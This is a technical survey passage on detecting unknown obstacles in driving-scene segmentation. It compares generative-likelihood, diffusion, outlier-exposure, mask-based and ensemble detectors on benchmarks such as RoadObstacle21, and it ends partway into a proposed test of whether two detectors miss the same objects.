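The obvious rule, flagging inputs with a low density (or likelihood) under the model, can fail even when the model is perfect. In a standard normal distribution with 100 dimensions, the log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 100, so the density at the origin is about $e^{50} \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$ times higher than at the sample. Yet nearly all samples lie about 10 units from the origin, and fewer than one in ten trillion lies within 5 units, because a ball of radius 5 has only $2^{-100}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 10.

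A detector that flags only low likelihoods would rate an input at the origin as the most familiar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that something similar happens in image models. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although no one had observed the model generating one.

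The problem also affects ordinary images. In an earlier paper, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and pictures of house numbers 2.39. With 3,072 dimensions per image, the house numbers were about 3,300 bits more likely than the kind of image Glow was trained on. The same happened with two other kinds of generative model. Reversing the score would not work in general, because a flow trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

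The cause is only partly clear. When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms of the formula, the mapped house numbers were slightly less likely, as they should be, but the stretching term was higher and outweighed this. However, a flow with the same stretching everywhere also had the problem. They could explain the difference in that kind of flow using the averages and variances of the two datasets and the shape of the model's density. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are common to most images. Changing the coupling layers improved detection, but the properties that help a flow generate realistic images can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

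None of these experiments used driving images, but by the same reasoning, a generative model might assign a higher likelihood to the plain side of an overturned lorry than to an ordinary busy street.

### Proposed remedies

The typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, Nalisnick and colleagues compute

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

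where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms on familiar batches.

A car cannot collect ten independent examples of an obstacle before reacting. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar likelihoods. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, even with 150 images per batch. With a flow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR photographs overlapped almost completely, so no likelihood threshold could reliably separate them.

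A likelihood ratio instead compares the model with a second one that captures only general background:

$$\text{LR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_b(x)$$

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains the background model $p_b$ on randomly altered images. With clothing images as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, the paper reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.091 for plain likelihood and 0.996 for the likelihood ratio. Digit images contain a lot of black background, which had dominated their likelihood.

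The improvement depends on the second model. *Resultant* (2024) measures a score by the difference between its averages on familiar and unfamiliar data. Switching from likelihood to the ratio changes that difference by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\log p_b(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p_b(x)]$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. If the background model gives unfamiliar images a lower likelihood than familiar ones, this number is negative and the ratio is worse by that measure. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) also objects that both models have to capture the background equally well. Its alternative replaces the background model with a measure of how complex an image is, based on the length $L(x)$ of its compressed file. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that this is still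 a likelihood ratio, with $2^{-L(x)}$ in place of the background density. One always has to assume something about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

Another approach is to model features instead of pixels, as *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) proposes, so that the density reflects an image's content more than its texture. Driving detectors already do this. Features often have several hundred dimensions, however, so they have the same problem as a 100-dimensional normal distribution, where almost all samples lie far from the point of highest density. Results on driving data also vary widely.

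### The same detector on two kinds of road

The figures below come from Shoeb and colleagues, except those for the Mahalanobis distance, which come from Grcić and colleagues. DenseHybrid trains with pasted outliers. DOoD is the diffusion detector from Galesso and colleagues.

| Detector | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP | LostAndFound-NoKnown FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
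| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 12.9% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Flow on embeddings | 61.70% | 10.36% | 0.82% | 46.38% |
| Image re-synthesis | 57.08% | 8.82% | 37.71% | 4.70% |
| JSRNet | 74.17% | 6.59% | 28.09% | 28.86% |
| FlowEneDet | 79.75% | 2.92% | 73.71% | 0.97% |
| DOoD | 79.50% | 3.70% | 64.30% | 2.60% |
| DenseHybrid | 78.67% | 2.12% | 87.08% | 0.24% |

The flow on embeddings (intermediate features of the network) beats the Mahalanobis distance on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where the roads resemble Cityscapes roads. On RoadObstacle21, which has varied surfaces, snow and night scenes, the flow is barely better than random scores, which would get about 0.3%.

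The component-level figures suggest why. The average sIoU, which measures the overlap between an obstacle and the regions predicted on it, was about the same on both sets (38% and 36%), but the average share of a predicted region that lay on an obstacle fell from 35% to 3%. The flow still outlined many obstacles, but it also flagged a lot of ordinary road. A density that closely fits Cityscapes asphalt gives low likelihood to other kinds of asphalt.

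Image re-synthesis also lost AP on RoadObstacle21, but its FPR95 went down. It seems to handle a new road surface better, perhaps because the comparison network can learn to ignore small differences in texture. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance is rough because the detectors do not all use the same network or layer.

Scores vary with the benchmark even when the images come from the same source. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Grcić and colleagues list an AP of only 4.7% for the flow and 5.7% for re-synthesis. One likely reason for the difference is that LostAndFound-NoKnown scores only the road area. On Fishyscapes Static, where the background comes from Cityscapes, the flow reached 62.1% and re-synthesis 29.6%. A flow seems reasonable when the test images closely resemble the training images, but a car cannot rely on that resemblance.

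### DOoD: removing noise from single features

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training data. DOoD, from Galesso and colleagues, applies one to the features of a transformer trained for segmentation on Cityscapes. It uses the attention keys, as the nearest-neighbour detector by two of the same researchers did. The model treats each patch's feature $x_0$ separately.

During training, the procedure scales the features to between −1 and 1 and mixes each one with random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution:

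$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The amount of noise increases with the step $t$, because $\bar\alpha_t$ decreases. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ by minimising the squared error. It trains only on features from Cityscapes, without stand-ins for unknown objects.

To score a new feature, DOoD adds noise in the same way and compares the direction of the predicted noise with that of the real noise:

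$$e_t = \frac{-\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\cdot \epsilon}{\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert\, \lVert\epsilon\rVert}$$

This is the negative cosine of the angle between them, and it ranges from −1 for a perfect prediction to +1 for the opposite direction. If the real noise is (1, 0) and the prediction is (0.9, 0.1), the score is −0.99. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.6), the score is −0.32, which marks the feature as less familiar. The final score adds up the results from steps 1 to 25, with more weight on the noisier ones:

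$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{25} \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; e_t$$

The method works because the predicted noise, with its sign reversed, points towards regions where training features are dense. For a familiar feature, this is roughly the direction back to its position before noise was added. For a feature far from the training data, the direction to the nearest dense region has little to do with the small random noise it received, so the predicted and added noise point in different directions.

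Diffusion models for images normally use a U-Net, a convolutional network that takes in the surroundings of each point. For DOoD, Galesso and colleagues replaced it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each feature separately. AP was higher with the MLP than with the U-Net, at 84.7% versus 67.3% on RoadAnomaly and 31.5% versus 25.9% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The U-Net gave high scores at the edges of unknown objects but low scores inside them. Neighbouring patches of an object have similar features, so the U-Net could use them to work out the clean feature and remove the noise even though the object was unknown. Image models that reconstruct unknown objects too well have the same problem.

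Galesso and colleagues compared the directional error, which their score uses, with the squared error of the predicted noise and the error after fully reconstructing the feature. They calculated AP using the first step alone and using the best single step.

| Score | RoadAnomaly, first step | RoadAnomaly, best step | Fishyscapes Static, first step | Fishyscapes Static, best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
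| Reconstruction error | 52.5% | 84.6% | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Squared error of predicted noise | 78.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Directional error | 86.7% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% |

At its best step, the squared error does as well as the directional error on RoadAnomaly, but finding that step requires labelled unknown objects. The directional error works best at the first step, so its main advantage is that it needs no tuning.

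For DOoD's main results, Galesso and colleagues standardise the diffusion score and the segmentation network's LogSumExp score, then average them. On RoadAnomaly, the diffusion score alone had an AP of 87.1%, the LogSumExp score 63.5% and the average 89.1%. On Fishyscapes Static, averaging raised AP from 75.2% to 79.3% but also raised FPR95 from 3.9% to 6.5%, so their claim that the combination is better than both parts holds there for AP but not for FPR95. The four-point AP gain on Static is also not very secure, because DOoD's AP there had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they repeated the evaluation on random subsets with 90% of the images.

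DOoD's performance also depends on the encoder. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP was 64.4% with features from the segmentation network SETR-L and 43.0% with those from Segmenter-B. FPR95 was around 28% to 30% with both, compared with 12.6% for GMMSeg. Galesso and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid of features, which is poorly suited to small obstacles. In one of their examples, traffic cones scored lower than some small, rare objects from known classes. Bad weather seems to be less of a problem. On WD-Pascal, a set of road scenes in adverse conditions, DOoD had an AP of 81.6% and an FPR95 of 6.8%.

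### Training a density against outliers

DenseHybrid takes its density from the segmentation network's own logits $s_i$:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i e^{s_i}, \qquad \hat p(x) = \sum_i e^{s_i}$$

The constant $Z$ normalizes the density, but computing it would require evaluating the network on every possible input. The detector only has to rank pixels, so it can omit $Z$ and use $\hat p$. The logarithm of $\hat p$ is the negative energy score at $T=1$, so DenseHybrid's generative part is a familiar output score trained differently.

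For that training, Grcić and colleagues paste objects from another dataset, ADE20K, into street scenes. They raise the density on ordinary pixels and lower it on pasted ones. The objective takes the difference between the two, so $Z$ cancels here as well. A small additional branch learns to predict the probability $P(d_{out}\mid x)$ that a pixel belongs to a pasted object. The final score combines the two:

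$$s(x) = \ln P(d_{out}\mid x) - \ln \hat p(x)$$

The argument for combining the additional branch with the density estimate is that they fail on different inputs. The branch can miss objects unlike anything pasted in during training, while the estimated density may be too high in regions without training data. Suppose the branch gives an ordinary road pixel and an unusual crate the same outlier probability of 1%, but $\ln \hat p$ is 12 for the road and 5 for the crate. The combined scores are −16.6 for the road and −9.6 for the crate, so the crate is still ranked as more anomalous.

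| Score | Fishyscapes Lost & Found AP | Fishyscapes Lost & Found FPR95 | Fishyscapes Static AP | Fishyscapes Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier probability | 42.9% | 42.1% | 47.8% | 41.6% |
| Density | 60.5% | 7.4% | 54.2% | 6.2% |
| Both | 63.8% | 6.1% | 60.0% | 4.9% |

These results are from validation images, averaged over the last three training epochs. On Lost & Found, the combination's lead of 3.3 points in AP is about the size of the reported spread (2.6 points for the density and 2.9 for the combination). The lead is clearer on Static, but the test objects there are pasted in, much like the training outliers.

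DenseHybrid's strong result on RoadObstacle21 may also be due to its training data. For the SegmentMeIfYouCan tests, Grcić and colleagues trained the network on images from Vistas and WildDash 2 as well as Cityscapes, so its training images covered a wider range of roads than those of detectors trained on Cityscapes alone.

Outliers can also supply the second density in a likelihood ratio. Shoeb and colleagues describe a version of UEM that models known and outlier features with a variant of GMMSeg and takes the ratio of the two densities. It reached an AP of 88.3% on RoadObstacle21, the highest of any generative detector in their survey, but the version of UEM with a discriminative model in the ratio reached 94.4%. A team that has suitable outliers and is willing to train on them may not need a generative model.

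### What a generative model can add to a distance score

Re-synthesis has the strongest theoretical case as a partner because it uses the pixels of the camera image again. In the earlier example of an animal's flank with the features of a bush, the segmentation network probably predicts vegetation, so the generator renders leaves where the camera image shows fur. Comparing the two images can then reveal a difference that is no longer present in the features. Re-synthesis also adds false alarms wherever the generator renders a known object badly. The case for re-synthesis rests on how the method works, and the separate AP figures for the two detectors cannot confirm it.

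A density fitted to the same features as the distance cannot help here, since those features do not contain the difference. The overlap goes further, because a nearest-neighbour distance is already a kind of density estimate. If $r_k(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th closest stored feature, the standard estimate is

$$\log \hat p(z) = -D \log r_k(z) + \text{constant}$$

A larger distance always means a lower estimated density, so ranking features by either gives the same order. Averaging the distances to $k$ neighbours, as the driving detectors do, changes the order only slightly. A flow, a mixture or a diffusion model fitted to the same features also estimates their density, but by a different method.

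Another density estimate can still be useful if the distance is a poor one. A mixture model can correct a Mahalanobis distance that treats two clusters as one. A diffusion model can learn from far more features than a nearest-neighbour detector can store. DOoD's training draws about 287 million features, counting repeats, whereas the nearest-neighbour detector keeps 100,000. But these are as much reasons to replace the distance with the new estimate as to use both. Both methods also tend to flag familiar objects that are rare in the training data. Shoeb and colleagues call this the main disadvantage of density-based detection, since a low density does not distinguish a rare known object from an unknown one.

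The two scores are more likely to complement each other if they use different features. For example, one could measure distances on DINOv2 features and fit a diffusion model to the segmentation network's features. Each score could then detect differences that the other score's encoder discards. None of the experiments described here tests this pairing on driving images.

*HYBOOD* (Lee, Ahn and Choe, 2025) gives a small example, from outside driving, of different measures responding to different changes. It trained a flow on handwritten digits and ranked several kinds of image corruption by how strongly each affected three measures. Fog ranked first by image complexity but fifth by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another and which responded mostly to noise. The digits under the fog were still digits, so a detector of unknown objects that responded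 to fog would be raising a false alarm. Pairing a distance-based detector with a model that reacts to different inputs is useful only if those inputs include unknown objects that the detector misses.

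## Adding an ensemble

Besides deep ensembles of separately trained networks, the word *ensemble* can refer to a detector that adds up many outputs of a single network. It is sometimes also used for a group of different types of OOD detectors, such as a distance score and an image generator, but here such a group is called a combined detector.

The members of a deep ensemble usually share one architecture and one training set, and differ only in random choices such as their initial weights. For each pixel, member $m$ outputs a list of class probabilities $q_m$. The ensemble's prediction $\bar q$ is the average of $q_m$ over all $M$ members. The simplest OOD score is the entropy of $\bar q$, called the predictive entropy.

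### Disagreement and ambiguity

The entropy of a list of probabilities is $H(q) = -\sum_c q^c \log q^c$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The predictive entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar q) = \underbrace{H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(q_m)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(q_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}}$$

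The mutual information measures how much the members disagree, and is zero if they all output the same probabilities. The average member entropy measures how unsure each member is by itself. Shoeb and colleagues identify the mutual information with uncertainty that more training data could reduce, which is the kind an OOD detector needs. The average member entropy reflects noise in the data, which more images of the same kind would not remove.

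With two members, two classes and natural logarithms, the split works out as follows.

| Outputs of the two members | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Average member entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| (0.50, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Predictive entropy is the same whether the two members contradict each other or are both undecided. Both might be undecided about a blurred pixel that could be road or pavement, even though both classes are known. Mutual information is low for that pixel and high only when the members contradict each other. Both scores are low when both members are 95% sure of the same class, so if they both label a moose pixel as vegetation with that confidence, their outputs don't reveal the mistake.

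Mutual information also produces false alarms. Suppose two members place the edge of a kerb two pixels apart. In the strip between the two edges, one member is 95% sure of road and the other is 95% sure of pavement, so the mutual information is 0.49 on ordinary ground. Shoeb and colleagues also point out that the two parts of the split are strongly correlated in many practical settings, so the formula doesn't separate them cleanly.

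Outlier exposure can train every ensemble member to give unknown objects, such as a crate, nearly equal class probabilities. The members then agree, so the mutual information falls towards zero on the objects the ensemble has learned to recognise as unknown, while the predictive entropy stays high. A team that trains its ensemble with outliers should therefore not score objects by disagreement alone.

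### Why members make the same mistake

Training does not push the ensemble members to make different predictions for unknown objects. They all learn to choose among the same 19 classes from the same images, so the same cues work best for all of them. If upright shapes on a pavement are nearly always people in the training data, every member can learn that shortcut, whatever its initial weights. Their predictions differ mainly on inputs where the training data do not determine the answer.

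*Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (2021) paired Mask R-CNN, an object detector trained on Cityscapes, with a second classifier. In RoadAnomaly images, Mask R-CNN labelled animals on the road as "person" with scores above 95%. The second classifier classified the same image regions and also labelled the animals as people, but its uncertainty was above 0.5 for 12 of the 13 wrong detections. It used feature maps from Mask R-CNN, so the two were less independent than the members of a deep ensemble. Still, the example shows that a second model's uncertainty can be useful even when the model repeats the wrong label.

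Adding more members does not remove a shared error. Suppose the error in each member's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five members reduce the variance to 60% of its original value and fifty reduce it to 51%, but adding more can never bring it below 50%. Different architectures, training images or pretraining could lower $\rho$, but different initial weights may not lower it much. The size of $\rho$ for unknown objects on real roads is an open question, because the usual benchmarks evaluate only the finished ensemble.

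### Deep ensembles on the driving benchmarks

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so after training. The detector runs the same image through the network several times and treats each run as a member of the ensemble.

Both methods look poor in the published results. On RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 1.06% for the deep ensemble, 4.88% for Monte Carlo dropout and 15.72% for the softmax confidence of a single network. In the original benchmark paper, Chan and colleagues report results on four test sets, including a slightly lower AP for Monte Carlo dropout on RoadObstacle21. The last row below is calculated from the share of unknown pixels in each set.

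| Score (AP) | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 17.7% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9% | 3.7% | 36.2% | 14.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 28.0% | 15.7% | 30.1% | 5.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 20.9% | 55.0% | 32.9% |
| Random scores | 14% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

On RoadObstacle21, with an overlap cut-off of 0.5, the ensemble found 23 of 388 obstacles and flagged 3,768 false regions, about 12 per image. Softmax confidence found 62 obstacles and flagged 1,503 false regions.

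However, the comparison does not test the scores fairly. Chan and colleagues computed softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance on a DeepLabv3+ network with a mean IoU of 90.3% on Cityscapes validation images. For Monte Carlo dropout, they used an older version of DeepLabv3+ whose mean IoU was 80.3%. Dropout still beat softmax confidence on three of the four test sets.

The weaker network may also explain a result that Chan and colleagues found interesting but did not account for. Monte Carlo dropout, the flow on embeddings and a classifier with an extra "void" class all did worse than softmax confidence on RoadObstacle21 and better on RoadAnomaly21. All three ran on that older network, so the way it responds to unfamiliar road surfaces could have caused the pattern.

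The paper gives less detail about the deep ensemble. Its members had the same architecture but different initial weights, and its score was the mutual information. The paper's list of networks and run times omits the ensemble, and the method description gives the number of members only as $M$. The printed formula for the score adds the average member entropy to the predictive entropy instead of subtracting it. This is probably a misprint, but code that followed it would rank ambiguity above disagreement, giving two undecided members a score of 1.39 and two contradictory ones only 0.89.

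The ensemble's results are suspiciously close to chance. To catch 95% of unknown pixels, it had to flag 91% of ordinary pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 90% on the Fishyscapes validation images, while random scores would flag 95% on either. Averaging several reasonable networks would not normally destroy the information in their softmax outputs, so the problem is probably the choice of score or the test setup. These results are a reason to distrust this particular ensemble, but they are weak evidence about ensembles in general. A fair test would be to train several copies of one network and compare a single copy's softmax confidence with the ensemble's average confidence, predictive entropy and mutual information on the same images.

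### EAM: many outputs in one network

Detectors that combine scores inside a single network have done much better. Most of them use Mask2Former, a segmentation network that divides an image into regions and then classifies each as a whole. *RbA* (2022) describes its three parts: a backbone that extracts features at several scales, a pixel decoder that turns them into detailed features for every pixel, and a transformer decoder that refines a fixed set of vectors called object queries. Each query $i$ produces a mask $m_i$, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a list of class probabilities $P_i$ for the masked region. The list covers the $K$ known classes and an extra class, void, for masks that contain none of them.

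*RbA* found that each query behaves like a classifier for one class against everything else. For example, one query responds to road and another to cars. A pixel that no query responds to may therefore be out-of-distribution.

EAM, from Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, builds its score from both outputs:

$$s_{\text{EAM}} = -\sum_i m_i \max_{k \le K} P_i(k)$$

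The score is high if no mask has a high value at the pixel, or if the mask that does has no known class with a high probability. Suppose a mask has a value of 0.95 at a road pixel and gives "road" a probability of 98%. The score is −0.93. If the only mask on a crate has a value of 0.1, the score is at least −0.1. If a mask on the crate has a value of 0.9 but its most likely known class has a probability of only 40%, the score is −0.36. In both cases, the crate scores higher than the road and so ranks as less familiar.

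The order of operations matters at class borders. An alternative score, AEM, adds up the masks for each class first, then takes the largest sum. Where a pixel has a value of 0.5 in both a road mask and a pavement mask, and each mask is classified with full confidence, AEM gives −0.5, which makes the pixel look unusual. EAM gives −1, the same score as a perfectly familiar pixel.

Grcić and colleagues compared these scores on validation images from Fishyscapes, without outlier exposure.

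| Score | Lost & Found AP | Static AP |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of a per-pixel network | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Value of the strongest mask only | 30.9% | 30.2% |
| Class confidence of the strongest mask only | 3.5% | 44.4% |
| AEM: both, added up by class first | 51.2% | 86.2% |
| EAM: both, largest class taken first | 52.0% | 87.3% |

Using both outputs raised AP over the better single output by at least 20 points on Lost & Found and by more than 40 on Static. The order of operations changed AP by only about a point, but EAM had fewer false alarms than AEM, with an FPR95 of 20.5% versus 28.0% on Lost & Found.

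Backbone size does not explain the advantage over per-pixel networks. With the same large backbone, Swin-L, a per-pixel network and Mask2Former segmented Cityscapes almost equally well, with mean IoUs of 83.2% and 83.5%. But the backbone still matters for EAM, whose AP on Lost & Found was 20.8% with the smaller ResNet-50. Using 100 masks instead of one per known class also raised AP from 33.5% to 52.0%, although segmentation accuracy rose by less than a point.

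These validation results did not hold on the Fishyscapes test images. Without outlier exposure, EAM's AP on Lost & Found fell from 52.0% in validation to 9.4% in the test. With outlier exposure, AP fell from 81.5% to 63.5% and FPR95 rose from 4.2% to 39.2%. According to Chan and colleagues, the validation set has only seven types of unknown object, which makes it a weak basis for choosing between scores.

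### What outlier exposure adds to EAM

To train EAM with outliers, Grcić and colleagues paste objects from ADE20K into street scenes and label the pasted pixels as void. The model learns to leave such pixels out of every mask, without any change to the training objective. With this outlier exposure, AP on RoadObstacle21 rose from 66.9% to 92.9% and FPR95 fell from 17.9% to 0.5%.

The outliers do not account for all of the improvement. The version trained with them also used street scenes from Mapillary Vistas, which cover a wider range of roads, while the version without them trained only on Cityscapes. Without outlier exposure, EAM had a lower AP than Galesso and colleagues' combination of nearest-neighbour distance and energy, which reached 72.7% on the same test set.

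Grcić and colleagues also compared different kinds of pasted content on validation images. The version with nothing pasted in (first row) was again trained without the Vistas images, so the gap between it and the others may not be due to pasting alone.

| Pasted content | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | RoadAnomaly AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained on Cityscapes only) | 52.0% | 20.5% | 66.7% |
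| Square patches from other training images | 77.0% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| Patches generated by a normalizing flow | 80.6% | 4.5% | 68.9% |
| Objects from ADE20K | 81.5% | 4.2% | 69.4% |

When the training outliers were square patches of ordinary street scenes instead of ADE20K objects, AP on Lost & Found was only 4.5 points lower, but FPR95 was more than twice as high. On RoadAnomaly, AP was almost the same with either type of outlier. The network therefore seems able to reach most of this AP without examples of unknown objects, which partly answers the concern that it just memorises the training outliers. However, pasted patches, unlike a real crate on the road, have sharp edges and mismatched lighting.

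EAM fails when an unknown object resembles a known class. If a mask for "person" covers an animal with a value of 0.95 and is 95% sure of its label, the score is −0.90, about the same as for ordinary road. The other masks cannot correct this because they depend on the same backbone, whose features for the animal already look like a person's. The results on RoadAnomaly21 show how severe this can be. Without outlier exposure, EAM could catch 90% of unknown pixels while flagging 20% of ordinary ones, but to catch 95% it had to flag 94%. The remaining 5% of unknown pixels scored as more familiar than 94% of the ordinary pixels. This problem is not apparent from EAM's AP of 76.3%. With outlier exposure and the extra street scenes, FPR95 fell to 4.1%.

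### UNO: a separate class for outliers

EAM uses the void class both for masks that contain nothing and for pasted outliers. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, separate the two. Their detector, UNO, adds a class for the outliers, so each mask has $K$ known classes, an outlier class and a no-object class. The score for a mask is

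$$s_{\text{UNO}} = P(\text{outlier}) - \max_{k \le K} P(k)$$

A pixel's score is the sum over all masks, weighted by $m_i$ as in EAM. The first term, called negative objectness, should be high for objects that resemble the training outliers. The second term is meant to detect objects that resemble neither the outliers nor any known class.

A mask on a familiar car might have 95% for "car" and 1% for the outlier class, so its score is 0.01 − 0.95 = −0.94. An object much like the training outliers might have 90% for the outlier class and 5% for its best known class, which gives 0.85. A more unusual object might have only 10% for the outlier class and 30% for its best known class. Its outlier probability is only nine percentage points above the car's, but its score of −0.20 is far higher than −0.94.

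Delić and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between the two terms. Their explanation is that the outlier probability depends mostly on a feature's direction, while the uncertainty depends on its length, because short features give less decisive softmax outputs. Some correlation is inevitable because both terms come from the same softmax. For example, an outlier probability of 90% leaves at most 10% for the most probable known class.

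UNO can train without real outliers by using patches that a normalizing flow generates while it learns alongside the classifier. The generative model then only supplies training examples and is not used for scoring in the car.

Shoeb and colleagues list the following results on RoadObstacle21, all with outlier exposure.

| Detector | AP | FPR95 | Component-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12% | 0.08% | 57.44% |
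| UNO | 93.19% | 0.16% | 77.65% |
| EAM | 92.87% | 0.52% | 75.58% |

In the survey, UNO and EAM rank fourth and fifth by AP but second and third by component-level F1. Their F1 scores are far above RbA's, so they seem to outline whole obstacles better. UNO's lead over EAM is small enough that differences in training could explain it. The survey has no LostAndFound-NoKnown results for either detector.

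### Cheaper ensembles

A deep ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of a single network. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training and memory, but it takes time to run the network repeatedly. Chan and colleagues measured 19.7 seconds per image for dropout and 2.0 seconds for the void classifier, which used the same type of network on the same graphics processor. A faster implementation could run the layers before the first dropout layer once and repeat only the later ones.

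Putting several output heads on one shared encoder takes even less computation. If the encoder accounts for 80% of a network's computation, a version with five heads needs $0.8 + 5 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times as much as the original. The heads are less diverse than separate networks, however, because they all receive the same features. If the encoder gives an animal's flank the features of a bush, that error reaches every head. Saving copies of one network at different points in its training avoids separate training runs, but running the copies takes as long as running a full ensemble. A team can also train one network to imitate the ensemble's average output. That network is fast, but it loses the disagreement between the ensemble's members unless it is trained to predict that as well.

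EAM and UNO need only one pass through a network, but the versions at the top of the benchmark use the Swin-L backbone, which has about 200 million parameters. Shoeb and colleagues consider this impractical for real-time use in a vehicle, and note that such scores do not transfer easily to networks without Mask2Former's structure.

Some recent work prioritizes diversity among ensemble members over saving compute. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds an ensemble from foundation-model encoders with different pretraining, which is a more promising source of independent errors than new initial weights. But the challenge tested segmentation of outdoor scenes, and segmenting known classes well is not evidence that an ensemble detects unknown objects.

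### Adding distance to an ensemble

A team with several separately trained networks can compute a distance score in each of them. The distances need a common scale first, because two networks can arrange the same images quite differently in their feature spaces. If $d_m(x)$ is the distance in member $m$, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are its mean and standard deviation on ordinary images kept out of training, the standardised distance is

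$$\tilde d_m(x) = \frac{d_m(x) - a_m}{b_m}$$

The detector can then use the average of these distances or their spread:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \tilde d_m(x), \qquad S(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\tilde d_m(x) - A(x)\big)^2}$$

The two respond to different situations, as this invented example with three members shows.

| Image patch | Standardised distances | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
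| Familiar road | 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Crate, far from the training data in every member | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| Animal, with the features of a bush in two members | 0.2, 0.1, 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.34 |

The spread across the three members barely separates the crate from the road, because all three place the crate far from the training data. The spread is much higher for the animal, which only one member places far from the training data. The average detects the crate easily and the animal less clearly, so it is the safer choice for a single score, and the spread is better added to it than used in its place. If every member maps the animal to the features of a bush, neither score detects it.

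Neither version appears among the detectors in the benchmark tables by Shoeb and colleagues, so the case for using them on driving data is only theoretical. Their memory and computation needs are easier to estimate. If each member stores 100,000 features of 384 numbers, at four bytes per number, it needs about 154 megabytes. Five members need about 770 megabytes and five searches for every patch.

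The members must also have different encoders. Five classifiers trained on one frozen DINOv2 encoder can predict different labels, but they share the same features, so their distances are identical and the spread is zero. An ensemble of distances on frozen features would need several foundation models, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, each with its own stored features.

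## Checking whether two detectors miss different things

A second detector helps only with the unknown objects that the first one misses. AP and FPR95 don't measure how many of those it catches, because they are computed for each detector separately. To find out, a team has to run both detectors on the same labelled objects and count the ones that neither flags.

### The joint-miss test

1. Set each detector's threshold on ordinary driving data so that both have the same false-alarm rate, such as 1% of familiar objects.
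2. Run both on separate data with labelled unknown objects, and list the objects each one misses. Pixel scores need a fixed rule for when an object counts as found, such as an alarm on at least half its pixels.
3. Count the objects that appear on both lists. These are the joint misses.
4. Repeat the count for each object size, object type, range (distance from the car) and kind of weather.

Suppose there are 100 unknown objects and each detector misses 20 of them. If the pair raises an alarm whenever either detector does, it misses only the objects that both detectors miss, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

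| Number of objects | Independent misses | Partly shared misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
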